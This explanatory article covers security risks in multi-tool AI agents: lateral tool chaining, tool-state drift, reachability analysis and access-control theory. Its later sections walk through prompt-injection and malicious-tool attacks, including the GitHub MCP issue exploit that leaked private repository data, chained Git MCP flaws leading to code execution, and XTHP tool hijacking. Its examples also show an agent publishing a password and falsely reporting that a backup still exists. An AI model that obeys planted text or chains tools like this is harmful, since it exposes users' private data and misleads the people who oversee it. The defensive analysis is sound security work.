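# Lateral tool chaining and tool-state drift: security risks in AI agents that use several tools

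## What is a multi-tool agent, and what do the two risks mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing a tool and reading the result. A tool is a software function that the model can call, with a name, a description, inputs and outputs. Some tools only look things up, but many change something outside the model, such as by sending messages, moving money or deleting files. A multi-tool agent has access to several tools at once.

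An agent that has several tools faces two security risks. In lateral tool chaining, the agent combines tools it is allowed to use into a sequence that does something nobody meant to permit. In tool-state drift, the agent acts on information that was true when it checked but has since changed. Both can happen even when every tool works as its developer intended. An attacker can cause either one, but both can also happen by accident.

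*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces how these systems developed. Language models first served as one component of a larger program, then were trained to decide when to call another program, and later began to alternate between reasoning and acting. One study it cites counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that a rising share of them take actions. That share matters because a tool that retrieves documents mainly adds to what a model knows, while tool use in general also lets the model change its surroundings, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

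### The agent loop, one call at a time

One example is an agent that maintains a software project. Users report faults on a public issue tracker, a website where anyone can post, and the agent works through the reports. It has five tools.

| Tool | What a call does | Who else has access |
|---|---|---|
| read_issue | Returns the text of a report on the tracker | Anyone can read and write there |
| read_file | Returns the contents of a file on the project's private server | Staff and other programs |
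| write_file | Creates or overwrites a file on that server | Staff and other programs |
| delete_file | Removes a file from that server | Staff and other programs |
| post_comment | Adds a comment under a report | Anyone can read it |

Ordinary software, called the harness, surrounds the model. According to *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the harness registers the tools, assembles the context, carries out calls, handles approval requests and manages sessions. The context is the text the model receives each time it runs. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training.

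Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to look into report 212. The harness sends the model this request with descriptions of the five tools. The model picks read_issue, with 212 as the input, and writes the call in a fixed format. So far the model has only produced text, and no tool has run. The harness recognises the text as a call, runs the function, and adds the text of the report to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer context. It might now call read_file on a log that the report mentions, then post_comment. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

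No programmer wrote this order of calls in advance. As *ChainFuzzer* (2026) notes, the model chooses both the tools and their inputs while the agent is running, so the sequence can differ between two runs on similar requests. A security reviewer can easily list the agent's tools, but it is much harder to list the sequences of calls the agent might make.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a single call as

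Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

where d is the tool, u the inputs, s the real state of the outside world before the call, f the result that comes back, and s′ the state of the world afterwards. The model draws its next action a from a probability distribution π that depends on h, the history of the task so far, and m, any notes or summaries that the agent keeps:

a ~ π(· | h, m)

Both risks are visible in these two lines. The second line does not include the real state s, so the model chooses based on earlier results and cannot directly observe the current state. Because h contains every earlier f, text from one tool can end up in the inputs of any other.

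Some definitions of an agent require more than this loop. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), the system must also keep state over many turns and carry out goal-directed plans. Either risk can arise with the simple loop alone, though longer tasks presumably give both more chances to occur.

### Servers, permissions, approval and injected text

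The five tools could come from one developer, but an agent's tools often come from several. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. A server supplies a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The harness passes the list to the model, sends the model's calls to the server and brings back the results. By July 2026, the main MCP software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) release note.

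MCP separates servers but not the data they return. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the harness opens a separate connection to each server and keeps the full conversation to itself, and no server should be able to see into another. This stops the server behind the issue tracker from looking at the server behind the private files, but results from both still enter the same context. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this a lack of context-tool isolation and treats it as a root cause of the attacks it studies. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool descriptions takes a compatible view: since users routinely mix tools from several servers, the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server.

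Permissions set which tools an agent may call and what it may call them on. For instance, an operator could confine read_file to one folder. Surapani and colleagues argue that a valid credential is not enough, and that the harness should check before each call, whether it reads or writes, that a person's delegation covers that action on that object. Zhang and colleagues add that permission to read a value does not include permission to transmit it.

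Human approval is a further check. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. In the blog post's example, an agent clearing out old files tries to call delete_file, and a dialog lists the files before any are deleted. But the same post reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can access). Even someone who reads the dialog carefully sees only one call and may be unable to tell which earlier call supplied the text in it.

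Prompt injection is the placing of text in data the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the contents of a web page or e-mail reach the model in the same form, and models cannot reliably tell them apart. In the maintenance example, anyone who can file a report can put text in front of the model. An agent that obeys such text becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can use. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of tool calls still dominate the field. Injection can start a harmful chain of calls, but such a chain can also start without it.

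### Where state lives

State means the facts about a system that a later action depends on, such as whether a report is still open or whether a file exists. A multi-tool agent deals with state in several places and controls few of them.

The text of report 212 is stored in the tracker, a remote service where its author can edit it at any time. The log, the configuration and the backups are in shared files, which staff and scheduled programs change without the agent making a call. A server may also keep session state between calls, such as a shopping cart, an open browser window or a half-finished database transaction.

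Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a server could issue a session identifier at the start, which every later request had to include. The July 2026 version removed these sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something now returns a handle, a short string such as a cart number, and the model passes it back in later calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The developers prefer this because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. But the cart itself stays on the server, which might delete it after a day without activity, while the handle remains in the model's context. The specification advises servers to return an explicit error in that case, so that the agent has a chance to notice.

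The set of tools is also part of the state. A server may add or remove tools, and a harness may keep an old copy of the list for as long as the server allows (five minutes in the specification's example).

Unlike all of these places, the context holds no live state, only a record of past readings. If the agent reads a file at ten o'clock, the context will contain only the ten o'clock version until another call brings in a newer one. Changing the record does not change the world. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) repeats a warning that "rolling back the message history does not roll back the world". If a harness erases every trace of a delete_file call from the context, the file will still be missing.

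### A password in public, and a backup that was there a moment ago

Report 212 is about a nightly data import that fails. The agent calls read_issue, then calls read_file on the import job's configuration. The file contains a wrong server address, which is causing the fault, and the database password two lines further down. The agent then calls post_comment to explain the problem, and the comment quotes the file, which puts the password on a public website.

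The agent was permitted to make each of these calls because it needs to read private files and answer reports to be useful here. The leak required read_file to load the private file into the agent's context and then post_comment to publish the text, since neither tool can do both. Lateral tool chaining means combining permitted tools so that the sequence reaches data or effects that no single tool was meant to give.

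Nobody attacked the agent in this example, but an outsider could try to get the same result by planting instructions in the report. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which written maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the public directory that maps internet names to addresses. The value is actually the server's access credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it there.

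In the drift failure, a maintainer asks the agent to free disk space by deleting an old database export, provided that a backup exists. The agent calls read_file on the backup and receives its contents, which confirms that the backup exists. Before the agent's next call, a scheduled clean-up program removes all backups older than thirty days, including this one. The agent then calls delete_file on the export. The call succeeds, and the agent reports that the export is gone and the backup is in place, but no copy of the data remains.

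Tool-state drift is a growing difference between what the agent assumes about a tool or the data behind it and what is true. The agent "assumes" a fact if its context records that fact from earlier and its next call depends on it, whether or not the agent has anything like a belief. A recorded fact that was correct when the agent read it but is wrong now is stale state.

The two failures need different remedies. In the first, the agent's information was accurate throughout, so rereading the configuration file would have changed nothing. In the second, no private text leaked, so a rule against publishing private files would have allowed every call.

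### Other names for the same failures

Neither term has a settled definition, and most researchers who study these failures use other words. Zhang and colleagues use the term "compositional attacks". Zhao and colleagues describe "parasitic toolchain attacks", in which text planted in an outside source leads the agent to collect private data and send it out. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) uses "tool-chain attacks" for any attack that combines unmodified components to produce harmful behaviour. It distinguishes these from the attacks it studies, in which the attacker makes a small edit to each of several components. All of these names refer to attacks, whereas lateral tool chaining also covers the accident with the configuration file.

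*ToolFence* (2026) describes a clear case of chaining, which it calls "cross-tool escalation", in which a request to summarise a chat conversation ends with the agent searching a cloud drive and sending a private document to an outsider. It contrasts this with a case in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a message from another source substitutes a different bank account. The agent calls only the tools that the user would expect, but the payment goes to the wrong person. This second case is borderline. The definition above covers it a little awkwardly, because the harm depends on where the account details came from and no unexpected tool is involved.

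The terms for drift are even less settled. Time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) is an old computer security term for a flaw in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then acts as if it had not. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the term to agents, where the change happens between tool calls and can come from an attacker or any other process. The lost backup fits this definition exactly. However, TOCTOU refers to a check and an action, while drift can exist for hours before any action depends on it. *STT-Arena* (2026) uses "stale-state execution" for agents that continue with an old plan after their surroundings have changed.

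"State drift" is the most confusing of the neighbouring terms. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses it for an agent that acts on an older version of a fact even though the current version is in its context. In the backup example, the current version never reached the context. A fresh call to read_file would have fixed that, but it would do little for a model that already has the correct fact in its context. "Drift" also has meanings unrelated to tools. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" for stored knowledge that gradually becomes less accurate, for instance through repeated summarising, and "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions.

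The word "lateral" comes from network security. An intruder who breaks into a company's network often reaches an unimportant machine first. In lateral movement, the intruder then uses stolen passwords, or the trust between machines on the same network, to go from one machine to another until they reach one that holds something worth taking. Harm builds up in a similar way in tool chaining. Both start from something of little value (an office laptop in lateral movement, a public fault report in chaining) and reach something valuable through steps that can each look routine.

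Unlike a network intruder, the maintenance agent enters no new machine and needs no stolen password to get from read_file to post_comment, because it already has permission to use both. A monitor that watches for strange logins would therefore detect nothing. Zhang and colleagues reserve the phrase "lateral propagation" for effects that spread to other agents or machines, which is closer to the older meaning. A chain of tools can do damage without spreading this way.

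## How can permitted tools add up to something nobody permitted?

An operator usually grants an agent its tools one at a time, but the password leak required two tools used in sequence. A reviewer can find such sequences before an agent runs them by describing what each tool needs for a call, what the call adds to the agent's context and what it changes outside that context.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes tools in a similar way, using an idea from planning software, which searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal. Each tool has a set R of facts it requires and a set E of facts it produces. An agent in state s can call the tool if s contains everything in R (R ⊆ s), and the state afterwards is s ∪ E, which is s with the new facts added. Babu and Iyer use this to show an agent only the tool it needs next. A security reviewer can use the same notation to check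 whether any series of calls leads to an outcome that nobody wants.

### What the agent can reach

The five tools of the maintenance agent look like this:

| Tool | What a call needs | What it adds to the context | What it changes outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_issue | A report number | The text of the report | Nothing |
| read_file | A file path | The private contents of the file | Nothing |
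| write_file | A file path and some text | A confirmation | The file now holds that text |
| delete_file | A file path | A confirmation | The file is gone |
| post_comment | A report number and some text | A confirmation | The text is public |

The set of facts an agent can reach through repeated tool calls begins with the facts it has at the start. Each round of calls adds whatever the callable tools produce or change. Some of the new facts make more tools callable, so the set grows until a round adds nothing new. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, calls the final set the closure and writes it cl(A), where A is the starting set. If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when the closure contains none of them, or cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

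Suppose the agent starts with only the number of report 212, and the report mentions the path of the import job's configuration file.

1. The number lets the agent call read_issue, which adds the text of the report and the path in it.
2. The path lets it call read_file, which adds the configuration, including the database password.
3. The number and the password together let it call post_comment, which makes the password public.

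If F contains "the database password is public", this starting set is unsafe. Private data enters the chain at read_file, the source, and causes harm at post_comment, the sink. Removing read_issue would break this path but not make the agent safe, because a user could type the file path into the request. Removing either read_file or post_comment would break every path to this outcome. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls a set of controls that together block every path to a harm a "cut set".

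Spera's algorithm does this calculation quickly. It gives each rule a counter of the needs still missing, lowers the counter as facts arrive, and applies the rule when the counter reaches zero. With n facts, m rules and at most k needs per rule, the running time is O(n + mk), which grows in proportion to the size of the description.

The method assumes that facts never expire. This is roughly true of the context, until the harness shortens it, but false of the outside world, where read_file no longer works on a path after delete_file has removed the file. The closure can therefore include outcomes that the agent could never bring about, but it won't omit any that the agent could, provided that the descriptions are complete and no tool depends on something being absent. The closure also does not show how likely the model is to choose a harmful sequence.

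### Data, authority and effects

In a data chain, private data reaches an outlet. The password leak is one example, and Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give another in *ChainCaps*. An agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and e-mails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of the four calls, but together they send out salary data meant for internal use. Jiang and colleagues call this "permission laundering", because the restriction on the spreadsheet is lost when its data is summarised.

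Some data chains have no private source. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes "privacy inversion", in which an agent derives a private fact from several innocuous sources. For instance, an agent could work out when someone's house is empty by combining their travel dates from a shared calendar with their address from a public directory. A reviewer who marked the private sources and traced paths from them would miss this kind of leak.

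In an authority chain, one tool finds a credential that another tool uses. None of the five tools accepts a password, so they can't form this kind of chain with one. Suppose the operator adds a sixth tool, query_database, which takes a password and a query, so that the agent can work with a small test database. Because read_file can supply the real database's password, the agent can now reach that database too, although nobody gave it access. A chain can also gain authority without a password. If write_file can change a script that a scheduled program runs, the new script will run with that program's rights.

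An effect chain is a series of steps that are harmless separately but destructive together. Deleting either the database export or the backup does no damage while the other copy exists. An agent that deletes old exports in one task and old backups in another can remove both copies with two calls to the same tool. A monitor that follows data from source to sink would detect nothing, because no private data moves and no credential is involved. To catch this, the reviewer has to add a rule that "export gone" and "backup gone" together mean "no copy left".

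Chains also differ in how one tool's result gets to the next. In a direct hand-over, the result stays in the context and the model copies it into a later call. In other chains, the result passes through a carrier, such as a file, a database record, a cache or the agent's stored memory. Say the agent uses write_file to save its notes on the failed import, including the password. A week later, a new session reads the notes and quotes them in a comment. Unless the password's source was recorded, nothing in the new session's context shows that it came from a private configuration file.

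A carrier can also connect two agents. Suppose one agent has read_file and write_file, and another has post_comment and a version of read_file that only works on a shared folder. Neither agent can publish the configuration alone, but the first can copy it into the shared folder, and the second can read it there and post it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) notes that shared state lets agents coordinate and also gives attackers a way in. A closure calculated for one session or one agent is therefore too small if other programs can read what that session or agent writes.

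### Why reviewing tools one by one falls behind

An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered triples. Order matters because a post can leak a file the agent has already read, but not one it reads later.

| Tools | Reviews of single tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 |

Ten times as many tools make more than a hundred times as many pairs and almost two thousand times as many triples. Reviewing the triples for 50 tools would take 9,800 hours at five minutes each. These counts leave out repeated calls, such as the two deletions above, and the different inputs a tool can take.

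However, most triples are harmless, and the closure calculation finds the harmful ones without listing the rest. It needs an accurate description of every tool and a list of forbidden outcomes. It also needs rerunning whenever a tool is added, since the new tool might supply the one fact that a harmful sequence lacked.

Checking only pairs would not be enough. Spera examined 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks and reports that 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contain a step that needs several earlier results at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is evidence that such steps are common in tool use, but not that dangerous steps are common.

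### The argument that safe tools do not make a safe agent

The argument has four premises:

1. Reviewing a tool establishes what an agent could reach with that tool alone.
2. Some forbidden outcomes require several tools, where one supplies something that another uses.
3. An agent can pass the result of any of its tools to any other.
4. Nothing outside the model stops the harmful combination.

Conclusion: every tool can pass its review while the agent can still reach a forbidden outcome.

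Spera proves with a three-element example that two safe sets of abilities can combine into an unsafe one. Let u₁ be the ability to read private files, u₂ the ability to publish text, and f the forbidden ability to publish private files. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. If cl(S) is the set S plus every ability the rule adds to it, then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so each ability is safe alone, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about this effect, and claims only that its precise application to AI agents is new.

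The proof assumes that the rules are fixed and complete, that abilities never lapse and that forbidden outcomes are named in advance. Spera also claims that the failure can arise only where a rule has several preconditions, which is true if the rules stay fixed and only the starting abilities vary. But if adding a tool means adding a rule, a chain of rules with one precondition each can also cause the failure. For example, an agent might start with a file path and have one tool that turns the path into private text and another that turns private text into public text. Neither tool alone can make the file's text public, but the two together can.

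Some of the paper's other theorems are less reliable. According to one, the gain from extra abilities is submodular, which means that each addition brings less as the set grows. The paper's guarantees for choosing abilities greedily depend on this. The three-element example contradicts it, because u₁ and u₂ add one element each separately but three together. According to another theorem, deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe one is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method for it. But the definition provides a fast method, which is to check that the set is unsafe and that removing any one member makes it safe. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets could still take very long, because there can be exponentially many. The three-element proof does not depend on either theorem.

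The premises that results pass freely and that nothing else intervenes depend on the particular harness. A harness that enforced rules over whole sequences of calls could make the last premise false, so the conclusion is only that a harmful outcome is possible. Matsuoka similarly points out that experiments in which each part of an attack works do not show that anyone has carried out the whole attack. Matsuoka analysed a scenario in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents and later triggers mass deletion, and found no public record of the complete sequence in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026.

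### Does a shell tool make the argument pointless?

Some agents have a shell tool, which runs any command the operating system accepts, or a tool that runs code written by the model. An agent with an unrestricted shell can read a private file and publish it in a single call. One could object that counting combinations of tools is irrelevant in that case, because one tool can carry out every chain by itself.

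This seems right for an unrestricted shell, which should fail its own review, so the argument about safe tools doesn't apply to it. But operators can put the shell in a sandbox with no network connection, where it can read the project's files but cannot send them anywhere. If the agent also has post_comment, which can send text, it can read a file with the shell and post the contents in a comment. A shell also hides chains from a monitor. Jiang and colleagues built a defence that sits between the agent and its tool servers, and they attribute its remaining failures to scripts and shell pipes, which move data where the defence cannot monitor it.

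General-purpose computing also limits how well anyone can predict what an agent will do. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), no algorithm can tell whether an agent coupled to a general computing device will run the equivalent of a given dangerous program. If the agent's context and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

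Undecidability rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, but a reviewer can still reach safe conclusions about particular agents. For example, a reviewer can know that a program in a sandbox with no outlet cannot publish anything, without having to predict its behaviour. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, therefore goes too far when it concludes from a similar undecidability argument that quantifying an agent's risk in advance is impossible.

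### Did whoever granted the tools accept their sum?

Another objection is that an operator who grants both read_file and post_comment has also permitted the agent to use them together.

The standard counterexample comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

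Someone had granted each of these permissions deliberately, but nobody wanted users to be able to destroy the bills. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. Inspecting the compiler's code would not have helped much, because the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler later received permission to write in the directory.

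Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it. For agents, this should help when the harm comes from a call acting on the wrong object, such as the wrong bank account. It helps less with the password leak, because the maintainer wants the agent to read the configuration and answer the report, and the harm comes from text passing between those two permitted actions. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk developed what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in a programming-language setting, and related it to research on information flow.

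Current software for building agents often has the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call, with its inputs, may go ahead. It audits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three control which tools the agent has, but by default none of them checks a call's inputs against a policy and refuses the call if they violate it.

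In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic had set the model's output in advance, so the test shows what happens after a model goes wrong but doesn't measure how often models do. Developers can add their own checks, but a list of approved values works only for fields like account numbers, not for the free text of a comment.

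The objection has some force when the combined effect is obvious. An operator who gives an agent only private files and a public outlet should foresee that the files could leak. The objection is much weaker when there are 2,450 ordered pairs of tools to consider, or when a server adds tools after the operator has given approval. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes risky tools that a task does not need as "standing capability" that attackers can exploit, which suggests that operators often grant more than they have thought through. The harm may also fall on people who granted the agent nothing, such as the employees in the salary spreadsheet.

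### What access-control theory settles for a fixed set of tools

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can determine in advance who might end up with which permissions. Their model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

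A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. A leak can be harmless, since an owner causes one by sharing a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the table before testing it. An agent that reads strangers' text should presumably stay in the table, however much its operator trusts it.

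No algorithm can decide safety for every such system. The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Subjects represent the cells of its tape, and rights record the symbols and the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the tape has to grow. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and it is a classic result that no algorithm can always predict whether it will.

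This proof depends on commands that create things. Without them, the table has only finitely many possible states, so an algorithm could in principle try them all. Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so solving it may still be impractical for large systems. They also stress that their general result does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) observed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, but they found a system in which the question is easy. In their take-grant model, a graph shows which subjects and objects hold rights over which others. A subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over something can pass its own rights to it. Subjects can also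 create new objects and give up rights. The algorithm in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the model puts no limit on creation. However, an administrator cannot restrict which of its rights a subject passes on.

| Setting | Can an algorithm decide what is reachable? |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary commands, with creation (Harrison and colleagues) | Not in general |
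| Arbitrary commands, without creation (Harrison and colleagues) | Yes, but PSPACE-complete |
| Take-grant rules, with creation (Lipton and Snyder) | Yes, in linear time |
| Fixed rules, facts only accumulate (Spera) | Yes, in linear time |
| Agent coupled to a general computing device (Franco and Gershenson) | Not in general; PSPACE-complete with finite limits |

An agent with a fixed set of tools and a fixed list of files is closest to the case without creation, so what it can reach is decidable. If the reviewer also treats facts as permanent, the calculation is fast. The maintenance agent does not quite fit this case because write_file can create new files. The reviewer can handle this by grouping files into a few kinds, such as private, public and backup, and accepting some false alarms.

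A larger difference is that an access matrix records rights, not text. When the agent posts the password, nobody gains the right to read the configuration file, and no other permission changes. Harrison and colleagues address this by representing a file read as a command that enters a "read" right in the matrix and immediately deletes it, so that even a momentary right counts as a leak. Similarly, the description of post_comment has to specify that the public can read any text passed to the tool.

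The results depend on the quality of these descriptions. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a defence that relied on descriptions of tools and data blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive.

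## How do attackers get an agent to combine its tools?

An agent that could carry out a harmful sequence of tool calls may never do so on its own, so an attacker has to influence which calls it makes. The attacker can write something the agent will read, supply one of its tools, or instruct it as its user.

| Who steers the chain | What the attacker must control | What the legitimate user does |
|---|---|---|
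| The author of outside text | A web page, report or file that the agent will read | Makes an ordinary request |
| The supplier of a malicious tool | One tool in the agent's set | Makes an ordinary request |
| A hostile user | An account or session that can instruct the agent | Nothing, since the attacker has taken their place |

### Instructions in a public issue

GitHub is a website where developers keep software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its official MCP server gives an agent tools for reading and changing the repositories in a user's account. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, which is GitHub's name for a report like number 212 in the maintenance example. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an outsider can use an issue to obtain private data:

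1. The attacker opens an issue on the user's public repository and includes text meant for the agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look through the open issues there.
3. The agent reads the attacker's text, follows it, and reads the user's private repositories.
4. The agent opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on the public repository. The pull request contains the private data, and anyone can read it.

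Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated these steps in Claude Desktop, an Anthropic application, with the model Claude 4 Opus. It had set up the repositories for the demonstration, and there was no real victim. The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs gives no success rate.

This chain works like the password leak, except that an outsider chooses what the agent reads and where the agent publishes it. Every tool worked as intended, and the agent became a confused deputy because the user's credential covered the private repositories as well as the public one. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server. Isolating servers from each other would not help either, because one server supplied all the tools in the chain.

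Narrower access would have broken this chain. The user could give the agent a credential for the public repository only, or the harness could limit each session to a single repository. Invariant Labs recommends both approaches and sells software that enforces the second. The user could also have stopped the attack manually, because Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default. But according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who still read the approval requests could have noticed that the agent was accessing a private repository after being asked about public issues.

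### A Git server next to a tool that writes files

No software was faulty in the GitHub case, but Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes flaws in one server that became much more serious when the agent also had a second one. Anthropic maintains an official MCP server that lets agents use Git, the program that records versions of a project's files, usually on the developer's own computer.

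Cyata, another security company, found three flaws in the Git server. An operator could configure the server for one repository, but the server never checked that calls stayed inside it. The server would also turn any folder on the computer into a repository. It also passed one input to the Git program unchecked, which let a caller overwrite files. To exploit these flaws, an attacker only needed to place text where the agent would read it, such as in a project's documentation or on a web page.

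With the Git server alone, that text could make the agent load private files into its context or delete files. To run a program of the attacker's choice, the agent also had to write files with particular contents. The Git server could not do this, but Anthropic's filesystem server and many code editors with built-in agents could. A Git repository's configuration file can name programs for Git to run during routine operations. The agent would create a repository with the Git server, write the configuration and the attacker's program with the filesystem server, and then use the Git server for a routine operation that started the program.

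In the notation of required and produced facts, "the attacker's program runs" requires both that a repository exists in a folder the agent can write to and that the repository's configuration names the program. The Git server produces the first fact, and the filesystem server produces the second.

TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata as saying that each server might look safe in isolation but that together they make a "toxic combination". This slightly understates the risk of the Git server on its own, which attackers could use to expose and delete files. They needed the combination only to run code.

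Cyata's first report to Anthropic, in June 2025, covered the missing check on repositories and the file reading, and Anthropic did not initially accept it. On its own, that flaw looks modest, because a file in the agent's context has not yet reached the attacker. Cyata submitted a second report in July that included code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and released a fix in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) dates the public disclosure to 20 January 2026, and TechRadar reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Unlike the GitHub problem, this one could be fixed in the usual way, by installing the new version.

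### Does planted text still work on newer models?

Simple injections succeed much less often against models released after Claude 4 Opus (May 2025). *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of tests for agent defences, tried three stock attack templates on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The templates succeeded in 0% to 5.0% of cases, and attacks written by hand for specific scenarios succeeded in 2.1% to 5.6%. *AgentDyn* attributes the low rates partly to weak attacks, and argues that finding strong ones against frontier models is still an open problem.

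*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports an even lower rate for agents that operate a web browser. None of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The raw count was 2 successes in 158 attempts, but both apparent successes came from a task whose scoring was unreliable because the correct bank balance had changed during the experiment. All 40 attempts to reproduce four earlier attack techniques also failed, although one of those techniques had a published success rate of 98% on GPT-4o.

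These results are good evidence that old attacks no longer work well on new models, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. A failed reproduction can mean that the model has improved or that the copy of the attack was worse than the original. Zero successes in 140 independent attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, which might be enough for an attacker who can post thousands of issues at almost no cost.

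### A tool that poses as a helper

The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so an attacker who supplies a tool can influence that choice through the description, without planting instructions in a document. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, introduced an attack of this kind called cross-tool harvesting and polluting (XTHP). In XTHP, a malicious tool's description presents it as a useful step before or after a popular tool.

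The attacker must first get the malicious tool into the agent's toolset. Li, Cui and colleagues argue that this is realistic for the libraries LangChain and LlamaIndex. Developers often import tools in bundles, volunteers write many of the tools, and some public collections accept new ones without review. But their experiments begin with the malicious tool already in place, so they do not measure how hard this step is.

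The attack then proceeds in two stages. In the first, called hijacking, the agent is led to include the malicious tool in its sequence of calls. For example, one popular tool fetches financial news about a company but accepts only a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. If the agent also has a tool described as converting company names into tickers, calling it first looks sensible. In the test, GPT-4o-mini tended to call the extra tool even though it could supply the tickers without it.

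Li, Cui and colleagues define successful hijacking as

P(T* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ P(T* | S) + ε, with ε > 0

where S is the agent's current context, T* is the set of legitimate tools that the model would most probably choose, and t is the malicious tool. In words, the model is more likely to select the usual tools together with the malicious one than to select the usual tools alone. They also require the agent's results to look much the same as they would without the malicious tool, so that nothing seems out of place.

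In the second stage, the tool either collects data, which is called harvesting, or corrupts it. Tools in these libraries cannot normally read each other's results, but each tool specifies the inputs it takes, and the model fills them in from its context. Suppose a user asks for the nearest airport to Cali in Colombia. A malicious tool described as a location checker can also list the user's current address as an input, supposedly to compare the two. If the address is in the context, the model may supply it, and the tool can send it to the attacker's server.

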